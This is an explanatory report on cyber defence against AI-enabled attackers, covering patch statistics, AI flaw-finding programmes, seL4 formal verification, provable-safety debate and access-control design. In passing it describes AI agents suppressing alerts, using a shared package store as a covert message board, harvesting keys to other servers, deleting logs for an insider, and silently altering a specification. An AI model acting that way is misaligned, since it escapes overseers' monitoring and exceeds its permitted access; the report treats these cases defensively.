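Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the entries on the government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median repair time presumably covers only completed repairs, since nearly three-quarters of the flaws remained at least partly open.

The typical workload had also grown. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to repair, up from 11. Multiplying by the shares above gives about four full repairs in each year:

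$$11 \times 0.38 \approx 4.2, \qquad 16 \times 0.26 \approx 4.2$$

This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations were repairing about as many flaws as before and had more to repair. If so, better advice about which flaws matter will help only a little unless organisations can also install more patches.

Verizon's data only weakly support its announcement's claim that AI has shrunk the defenders' window "from months to mere hours". CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025. Most of the long decline in Google's measure of time to exploit also came before AI agents could exploit vulnerabilities at all.

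### From entry to detection

In the fastest case CrowdStrike recorded in 2025, attackers moved laterally 27 seconds after entry, and in one intrusion they began copying data out within four minutes. The company attributes the faster average to AI and reports an 89% increase in activity by "AI-enabled" adversaries. That number would rise whenever another group adopted AI for any purpose, even if AI didn't make the group faster.

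Attackers can speed up greatly without AI. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason was a new commercial arrangement, in which the first group installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later. The second group doesn't necessarily start work at once. In one case that Help Net Security describes, it did nothing by hand for about 70 minutes, so a company that acted on a minor malware alert within the hour could have stopped the attack before it spread beyond one machine.

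Detection is much slower. Fourteen days is nearly 700 times as long as 29 minutes, and it excludes response time, because Mandiant counts only until somebody notices the intruder. Companies that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those that heard of it from outsiders took 25. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days mainly to more espionage cases and more North Koreans working under false identities, both with a median of 122 days, so the rise doesn't mean that monitoring got worse. Over the same period, the share of organisations that first found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

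The longest intrusions often use devices that nobody monitors, such as routers and remote-access gateways, which can't run ordinary endpoint protection. Intrusions that used one program hidden on such devices lasted 393 days on average. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have no record of how such an intruder got in.

Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and says most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. This is a careful judgement from a company that sells AI defence products. But it covers the year before the CAIRN and ARTEX campaigns, so it is not evidence about them.

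### Three days for the worst flaws

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal civilian agencies to repair their most dangerous flaws within three days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies must meet the directive's deadlines in every case from about 7 December. CISA (2026) wrote that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and exploitation of the flaw, which is more cautious than most vendors' wording.

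The order replaces a general severity score with four factors: whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attack gives them. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* explains that the three-day limit applies to flaws in internet-facing systems when attackers already exploit the flaw and can automate the attack. If they can't automate the attack or take complete control of the system, the agency has two weeks.

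A three-day deadline is about one-fourteenth of Verizon's median repair time, but it applies to few flaws. At one agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. An agency with 5,000 open flaws and the same mix would have 50 to repair within three days.

The deadline can't protect the first victims because it applies only after a flaw has been exploited. CISA also requires agencies to look for signs of an intruder, since a patch "generally does not evict" one. The deadline doesn't cover exploited flaws that are missing from CISA's list. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells a fuller list, but the gap is large enough that an owner should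 consult more than one list.

Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that anyone will check whether agencies assess their risks properly, given what he calls deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. Private companies don't have to follow the order, but FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory for its providers (FedRAMP, 2026).

### From a found flaw to a running fix

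Defenders also use AI, and it finds far more flaws than software owners repair. The AI Cyber Challenge final, held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, tested both finding and repairing flaws. Seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. The organisers could count the flaws the systems missed because they knew what they had planted, which nobody can do for ordinary software.

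Google has separate agents for finding and repairing software flaws. In 2024, Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, found one in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release, so users didn't need to install a fix. CodeMender, which writes repairs, contributed 72 to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025, and people reviewed each one.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. The company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to search their own software for flaws, and it also used the model to search open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count for the open-source search, which stood as follows on 2 November.

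| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, partly without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No count |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to take the company's word for its data. Anthropic replies to the first point that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explains part of the gap, because many of the reports were recent. The company's public ledger showed only about 2,300 at the end of August. But even if all 629 patches were for those earlier reports,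 just 27% of them would have been patched.

The ledger partly addresses Schneier's second point. Anthropic publishes a digest of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the details, but they can't tell from a digest whether the flaw matters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the company claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. An owner who prioritized repairs by Claude's ratings would treat far too many flaws as urgent.

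The 94% confirmation rate also needs careful interpretation because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix. To its credit, the company lowered several totals that had been too high in November, after discovering that many reports were duplicates.

Owners repair flaws in their own code much faster than volunteers repair flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic says businesses used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while by late May volunteers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some volunteers asked the company to slow down. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* describes a similar service that had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June 2026, with human reviewers marking over 70,000 findings as fixed. These totals don't show how effective OpenAI's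 programme is relative to Glasswing's open-source work, because the two count different kinds of findings and OpenAI's customers could change the code themselves.

A released patch must then reach the machines that need it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help, and browsers generally update themselves. Mythos Preview also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a component in billions of devices. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but many device makers must build the fix into their own products, and some of those products may never get another update. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, as Google's discovery of exploit_agent demonstrated. None of these programmes has published the number that matters to owners, which is how many fixes have been installed.

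### Whether defenders can run out of flaws

Anthropic expects software to become much safer after a dangerous period, because developers will eventually use models to catch flaws before release. Garrity is sceptical of the company's figures but agrees that defenders currently benefit more. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped to find, close to the rate for all flaws.

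This comparison leaves out the flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. It was also made early, as CyberScoop notes that none of the main AI search programmes ran for the whole half-year. Microsoft's July 2026 update then repaired 622 flaws, about three times the previous record of 206, set in June.

The optimists' strongest argument is that a program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who finds them all can leave attackers nothing to exploit. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) suggest that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once both sides search for flaws thoroughly enough.

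A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has $n$ flaws. The attacker finds each with probability $a$, and the defender independently finds and repairs each with probability $d$. The attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

$$1-\bigl(1-a(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has an 18% chance of finding at least one that the defender misses, because few flaws are known to anyone. The attacker's chance rises to 99.7% when each side has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, then falls back to 18% at 99% and to 2% at 99.9%.

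Sceptics answer that the formula counts a flaw as gone once the defender repairs it. If each repair has only a 90% chance of reaching a particular machine, $d$ in the formula becomes $0.9d$. When $d$ is 99%, the attacker's chance is then 90% instead of 18%. Searching harder, so that $d$ rises to 99.9%, lowers it only to 88%. Beyond a certain point, defenders gain almost nothing by finding more flaws until they install more of the repairs.

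Real searches aren't independent. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them, so some overlap clearly exists. But different models also find different flaws, as the ExploitGym results showed.

Defenders also can't easily tell when they have finished. The 271 flaws Mozilla found were over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. If a team had stopped when the older model found nothing more, most of those flaws would have remained, and an attacker with the next model could have found them.

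Attackers also use many weaknesses that the best-staffed teams can't fix. A third of the newly exploited flaws in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, and most of those were in WordPress add-ons. A model can't repair a router whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and searching source code doesn't protect an administration page with a weak password, which is how the FortiGate attacker got in.

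The optimists are therefore probably right about browsers and large cloud services, whose makers have the staff to fix flaws and can deliver updates directly. The optimists have much less evidence for other software, and most organisations use both kinds.

### Who gets the strongest models

If defenders need a head start, AI companies can give them one by restricting access to their best models at first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Companies can also relax safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, exempts approved security professionals from certain safeguards.

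OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. The more permissive level, Daybreak Red, covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and advanced research on flaws. The model refuses some requests even from approved users, and SiliconANGLE reports that it won't look for weak points in production systems.

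These programmes respond to the problem Hugging Face's investigators had with refusals. Defenders may also need a working attack to check whether a flaw is dangerous. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker will block those defenders too, and a looser one will let some criminals through.

Under trusted access, a provider decides what to allow based on who the customer is instead of what they request. Trusted access is as vulnerable to stolen credentials as other forms of access control. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring strong logins and monitoring how each customer uses the model, though monitoring gives customers somewhat less privacy.

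Another fair objection is that vetting favours large organisations. Glasswing's roughly 200 participants include many of the companies already best able to patch, while small organisations lack the staff to apply and have little use for a model that writes exploits. Access through other companies' products may help. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds its models into security products customers already use. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators and similar defenders.

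The value of a head start depends on what defenders finish before it ends. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. More access to models would lengthen the list of known flaws, but maintainers need help with repairs. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, is meant to provide that help. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 open-source projects have joined, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL.

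## Evidence from systems built to withstand any attacker

A team that finds and fixes flaws one at a time rarely knows how many remain. For a small amount of software, engineers have instead proved that entire classes of flaw are absent. If such a proof is sound and its assumptions hold, it protects as well against an attacker who never tires, spends freely and does not fear arrest as against any other.

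### What the seL4 proofs cover

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so one flaw in it can give an intruder control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only what a kernel must and leaves everything else, such as file storage, to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, few enough for its makers to verify formally. They wrote a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification, and a computer checked every step. The proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has tested.

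*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) describes several linked proofs. The central one shows that the C code meets its specification. Another shows that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so a faulty compiler can't introduce an error. Further proofs show that the specification enforces access control.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a reference to something, such as a block of memory, combined with a set of rights to it. The kernel stores all capabilities where programs can't forge them. Suppose program A's only capability involving program B is the right to send it messages. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) explains, the most A can then change outside itself is B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running. This is true whatever code A runs, and neither program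 can ever gain more authority than the access policy allows.

If the proof rules out an action, an attacker cannot succeed at it, no matter how many times it tries, unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The hardware must work as its model predicts. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs can't read one another's secrets also leaves out timing channels, through which an attacker works out a secret from how long an operation takes.

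The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. This is the project's own record, but it shows the pattern one would expect if the proofs work.

CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, provides a more independent check. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the computer scientist John Regehr found 325 bugs in various compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. In CompCert, his tests found bugs only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Random testing is less clever than an AI agent but can continue for as long, and about six processor-years of it found no bugs in the verified part.

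### The price of a proof

Klein and colleagues recorded how much labour each part of seL4 took.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and methods | 9 |
| Specifying the kernel and proving that the C code matches | 11.5 |
| Verifying a faster way to pass messages | 0.4 |
| Proving that the kernel protects data from changes and leaks | 4.1 |
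| Verifying the compiled machine code | 2 |
| Formally describing who holds which capability | 2 |

Other accounts give lower totals because they leave out some of these rows. The first complete proof had 200,000 lines, roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

The proof found 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and early work on a second version of the kernel had already found. Many were typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A common mistake in the design was a missing check on something the user supplied, which is roughly what went wrong with the gym's cancellations.

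Much of the cost was for methods that others can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need 8 person-years, or $127 per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4. They set this against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a lower level of certification. It is still far too expensive for most software. An application with a million lines would cost

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \$127 = \$127 \text{ million}$$

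even if the cost per line didn't rise with size. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for such detailed proofs at around 100,000 lines.

The proof also has to be updated when the code changes. Small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three more days to verify. A verified program should need fewer urgent patches, but when it does need one, its owner must either wait for the updated proof or run code that the proof doesn't yet cover.

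### A helicopter with the attacker on board

Few organisations can verify all the software they run. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether a small verified core could protect a vehicle that otherwise ran ordinary software. DARPA paid a red team of professional testers to break in. The team had the design documents and all the source code, so the defence did not depend on keeping the design secret.

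The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in every one. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and made it ignore its operator. They could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, or flown it wherever they wanted.

The helicopter's mission computer, which receives orders from the ground, had run one large program on Linux. Boeing's engineers then divided that program's work among isolated components on top of seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version of the design, in which one small component held the cryptographic keys and passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in a separate partition, because replacing it would have cost too much and isolation made its flaws less dangerous.

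The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in remotely. DARPA also gave them root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition, to simulate a successful attack on the camera software. They could destroy the camera software, but they could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter kept flying during an attack by rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The safety pilot aboard never touched the controls.

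At Hugging Face, agents that controlled one server soon found keys to others. The helicopter's camera partition held no such keys and had no way to read them, so the red team could affect only the camera system, even with root access. This limit did not depend on anyone noticing the intrusion or responding to it.

A compromised camera could still send false information. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the Little Bird could navigate by its camera, for example by circling a point the camera had locked onto. The mission computer therefore checked the camera's data before using it. A later version also had a verified geofence, which kept the aircraft inside a set area even when other software misbehaved.

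The trial did not allow the red team to jam the radio, flood the link to the ground station or tamper with the hardware. The designers also assumed that nobody could guess the cryptographic key. An attacker who stole the key could have sent commands that the aircraft would accept, although the software recognised only a fairly small set of commands.

DARPA's *HACMS* slightly overstates the result when it says the design "mathematically guaranteed" that the attackers would stay in their partition. seL4's isolation had a proof, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument connecting that proof to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. Much of the other new code was written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program behaves correctly.

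Six weeks is also short compared with the attack time an operator could buy today by running a thousand agents. In August 2021, DARPA let hackers at DEF CON attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, reported that they failed. A conference gives attackers even less time, so the proof remains better evidence than either trial. The trials are most useful for showing that engineers could build a working aircraft around seL4.

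### Removing one kind of flaw

Ruling out one common kind of mistake takes much less work. In C and C++, a program can accidentally read or write memory outside the area meant for it, and attackers can often use such an error to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty program or by stopping it when the error occurs.

Google's Android operating system provides the best large-scale evidence. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to the security firm ThreatDown. Google (2025) reports that the share then dropped below 20%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common.

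Google achieved this by writing more of its new code in Rust, without replacing most of its old code. The Android Open Source Project had judged it infeasible to rewrite the memory-unsafe code, which then made up over 70% of the platform. The approach worked because new code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws, while developers gradually find and repair those in old code.

The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google's Jeff Vander Stoep as saying that Rust code had a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws for its size as Android's C and C++ code. The two kinds of code differ in age and purpose, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 1,000. Google also withdrew Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. A company starting a new program therefore has little reason to write it in C or C++ unless the program depends on older code or special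 hardware.

Memory safety does not prevent problems with passwords or permissions. A booking site written in Rust could still let one member cancel another member's booking. Many online shops already use PHP, which is memory-safe, but CAIRN's agents got in through other kinds of flaw.

Hardware can protect some of the old code that nobody will rewrite. In CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, every pointer (a value that locates something in memory) carries limits on which memory the program can access through it and how. The processor blocks any access outside those limits, and software can't forge a pointer with wider limits. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with related protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. But CHERI needs new processors and recompiled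 software, and few products use it.

Memory tagging, which Android supports on some newer Arm processors, is easier to adopt but weaker. The processor gives each block of memory a small tag and checks that the pointer has the same one. With 16 possible tags, a random guess has one chance in 16 of passing. If a service restarts after every crash, an attacker who keeps guessing succeeds within 50 attempts with probability

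$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{50} \approx 96\%$$

If the owner treats the first such crash as an attack and keeps the service down, the attacker's chance of success stays at about 6%. Unlike CHERI's limits on pointers, tagging therefore depends on the owner responding quickly.

### What AI finds in carefully tested code

Proofs would be less valuable if careful code review worked almost as well, and the evidence on that from AI searches for vulnerabilities is mixed. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, although OpenBSD's developers are known for reviewing their code with security in mind.

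Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, calls the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He sees no evidence that it did much better on his code than earlier tools. Those tools had already helped remove the easier bugs, so the remaining ones are harder to find. He notes that curl is only one program and that the model may do better elsewhere.

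Both accounts can be right. Repeated searches had evidently made curl a poor target, and any owner could copy that approach without writing a proof. But decades of review missed the OpenBSD flaw, and nobody can know in advance which programs still contain such a flaw. No prominent report describes an AI finding a defect in seL4's verified code, but this is only weak evidence in its favour because it is unclear how hard anyone has tried.

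### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may be wrong. If the gym's specification had allowed any logged-in member to cancel any reservation, verified software would have cancelled the stranger's place.

The same problem arises when the owner sets up the access rules. A verified kernel would have let Hugging Face's connector use the administrator rights it held by mistake. Even a modest system on seL4 has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, far too many to check by hand. The CAmkES framework generates them from a diagram of which components may communicate, and can prove that the result matches the diagram. An engineer still has to check that the diagram doesn't connect components that should be separate, but this is realistic with a dozen connections.

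A login check that has been proven correct will still accept a stolen key. Proofs about software also can't stop a person from approving a bad request, as some dataset owners did at Hugging Face.

Hardware sets another limit, because programs that share a processor can affect each other's speed, which can leak information between them. Researchers who examined common Intel-type and Arm processors found that some had no way to clear all the shared state that causes this, so even a perfect kernel could not close every timing channel. A bank worried about this could run its most sensitive work on a separate machine.

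A proof's assumptions also restrict how an owner may use the software. Defects have turned up in seL4's unverified multicore version, for example, so an owner who turns on extra processor cores for speed may lose the guarantee. Someone in the organisation has to know which settings the proof covers and stop colleagues from changing them.

### Whether only proofs can hold

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is far more capable than people. Such an AI could find flaws that human testers miss and deceive the people watching it. But it can't do what a valid proof shows is impossible, however intelligent it is.

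Their second argument is that a proof can be very hard to find, but a small program can check it mechanically. People could therefore let a powerful AI write both the software and its proof, and run the software only if the checker accepts the proof. They wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware that won't run code without a proof.

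In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an AI system that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the system had learned into an ordinary Python program, and researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he thinks the approach could support a law against building human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds.

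Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, while most of the harm people fear from AI happens in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could reason from. Even with such rules, a proof about a real event would need accurate data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* uses the example of proving that a piece of DNA is harmless. Biologists don't know what much of the body's RNA does, and the proof would also have to cover quantum chemistry. The talk supports verified software but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because companies that built only verified tools would lose to those that built general AI.

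Supporters of provable safety concede that engineers' limited use of formal methods so far suggests serious difficulties. But they argue that past experience may be a poor guide, because future attackers will be much stronger and AI will be much better at mathematics. Engineers can also design systems to be easier to verify, as seL4's makers did by keeping the kernel small.

The critics are right about biology, but their objection is much weaker for access control in software. Whether a member may cancel a reservation depends on records in a database, which are already symbols. A proof can settle that question if someone has specified the right answer.

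Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that *only* proofs are enough is harder to accept. Their own approach relies on cryptography, and nobody has proved that widely used ciphers are unbreakable. Defenders trust them because decades of expert attacks have failed. Some protections are also too simple to need a formal proof, such as deleting a customer list so that no agent can steal it from the company.

### When models write the proofs

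The case for verification would be much stronger if AI made it cheaper. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, tests AI models on a set of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and a proof that a checker accepts. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

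These programs are mostly short, and seL4's parts depend heavily on one another, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could verify a kernel. But the results are from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. A wrong proof also does little harm here, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so easy repetition helps the defender as well as the attacker.

People would still have to decide what the software should do. Writing seL4's main specification took only about four person-months, so models could in principle do nearly all the work of the proof. But the first stage of that proof led to some 300 changes in the specification, many of them because the design was wrong, and the researchers came to understand the kernel better by struggling with the proof. If a model does that work and changes the specification to make the proof easier without telling anyone,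 the owner may end up with a valid proof of the wrong property. Somebody should therefore review every change to the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

Cheaper proofs also don't guarantee that anyone will install verified software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: missing tools, high costs and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. AI could help a great deal with the first two. But adoption requires a verified replacement to work with the owner's existing systems, and many owners haven't even installed free patches.

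## An architecture for attackers without restraint

Most organisations will keep running software that nobody has verified, and they have to assume that an AI agent can find a flaw in it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made a similar assumption in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they proposed eight principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. The table pairs each principle with a later case in which it mattered.

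| Principle | Meaning | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small enough to inspect | seL4's makers could verify about 10,000 lines of code |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule allows the request | Hugging Face's cluster accepted a program that asked for a whole server |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | The gym's software did not check cancellations |
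| Open design | Don't depend on a secret design | The helicopter's attackers had its source code and still failed |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | A single password protected the FortiGate administration pages |
| Least privilege | Give only the permissions a job needs | Hugging Face's connector had unlimited rights |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible | OpenAI's agents turned a shared package store into a message board |
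| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Some dataset owners approved the agents' requests for access |

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered two ideas from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One is the work factor, the effort needed to defeat a protection compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values (26⁴). Typing them all at a terminal takes about 26 days at five seconds each, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The time needed for guessing is easy to calculate, but attackers defeat many protections by finding a mistake in the software instead, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long that search would take.

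The other idea is compromise recording, making sure that a theft leaves a trace. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet does this, because the thief has to damage the cabinet. A computer break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can alter the records.

Rate limits rely on the first idea and monitoring on the second. Smith (2012) found that most analysts and developers had come to accept both. That was reasonable while skilled attackers were scarce, but agents make searching for mistakes much easier. OpenAI has also reportedly seen its own agents suppress alerts. The old doubts therefore deserve more weight now than in 2012. Rate limits and logs still belong in the design, but the rest of it has to work when they fail.

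### Checking every request

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded complete mediation as the main foundation of a protection system. It means checking every access to data, during start-up, maintenance and recovery as well as normal operation. A company can achieve it by putting a gateway in front of its data and giving programs no other route to it. The gateway checks each request's sender, operation and record, and refuses the request unless a rule allows that exact combination.

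Refusing by default also makes mistakes easier to find. If the gym's system had refused by default and its programmers had forgotten the rule for cancellations, no member could have cancelled, and they would have complained the same day. The actual mistake let anyone cancel anything, which ordinary members had no reason to notice.

Access rules may assume a well-behaved user. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline clerk who could cancel the reservation of anyone whose name he could supply. An agent with the clerk's login could cancel reservations by working through a list of common surnames. A safer rule would also require something only the passenger has, such as a booking code.

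NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes gateways that also check the device's health, the data's sensitivity, the user's location and whether the user is behaving as usual. Checking the device helps a great deal against stolen passwords, but checking behaviour is less dependable because an agent that acts slowly may look normal.

All this checking takes time, so programmers are tempted to store the answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. Storing answers often saves little time. If a check takes two milliseconds and a page needs 50 of them in a row, the page loads a tenth of a second later. That delay is acceptable on a booking site, but a trading system might need to store answers for a few seconds.

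Smith considers complete mediation obsolete because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of the access decision in a modern network. He is right about incoming email, where no single device has enough information to recognise every hidden virus. His objection is weaker for a customer database, since one gateway can inspect every request to it.

Most of the effort goes into writing the rules. A service with 200 operations and five kinds of user has 1,000 combinations to consider. The default covers the ones nobody needs, but someone who understands the business has to decide the rest.

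### Authority that expires

An access check doesn't help when the attacker has a valid credential with broad permissions. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, so they didn't have to break into Salesforce itself. DZone reports that these long-lived tokens gave access to systems at more than 700 organisations over about ten days.

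A stolen token is much less useful if it expires within minutes, covers a single task and works on only one device. A program gets such a token by proving its identity to an issuing service, which confirms that a task is waiting and returns a token for that task alone. The program then signs its requests with a key that never leaves the machine's hardware, so a copy of the token is useless on any other device.

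In Mandiant's investigations, intrusions went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A thief who copies a permanent key and goes unnoticed for that long can use it about 2,000 times as long as a ten-minute credential. But an agent that still controls the machine can request a new credential whenever the old one expires, so short credential lifetimes work best when the company also replaces its machines often.

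Administrators should also hold rights only when they need them. An engineer who has to repair a database would request rights over that database for an hour, and a colleague would approve the request. At any other time, an agent that took over the engineer's laptop would have no administrator rights to use.

Short-lived credentials add a new point of failure, the service that issues them. Downtime of 0.1% adds up to almost nine hours a year. If credentials last eight hours, about seven in eight programs would get through a one-hour outage unaffected, but with ten-minute credentials, everything would stop within ten minutes. A company needs a spare issuer, and probably an emergency account that takes two people to open and sets off an alarm when used.

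### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI concluded from the July attack that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. For its riskier tests, it is putting one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundaries.

It is hard to make layers of defense independent. Two firewalls of the same make, managed from the same console, share both their flaws and their administrator. For each pair of layers, the owner should ask whether a single stolen credential, software flaw or human mistake could disable both.

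Using different products means staff must learn and patch both, and a security product with access to every machine can itself give attackers a way in. This is probably worth doing only at a few important boundaries, such as the one between production systems and backups.

Monitoring needs the most separation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance includes an invented case in which a company gives an AI agent broad write access so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The deletion would have failed if the company's machines could only add entries to a log in a separate account. That account also needs its own administrators and login system.

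An agent that controls a machine could still send false entries or stop sending any. The monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when entries stop unexpectedly.

### Limits on total damage

Some attacks will get past every check, so the design also has to limit how much they can take or destroy before somebody intervenes. RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights of advanced AI models from theft. It points out that these files take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. If a company allows only 1 MB a second to leave its network, a terabyte takes

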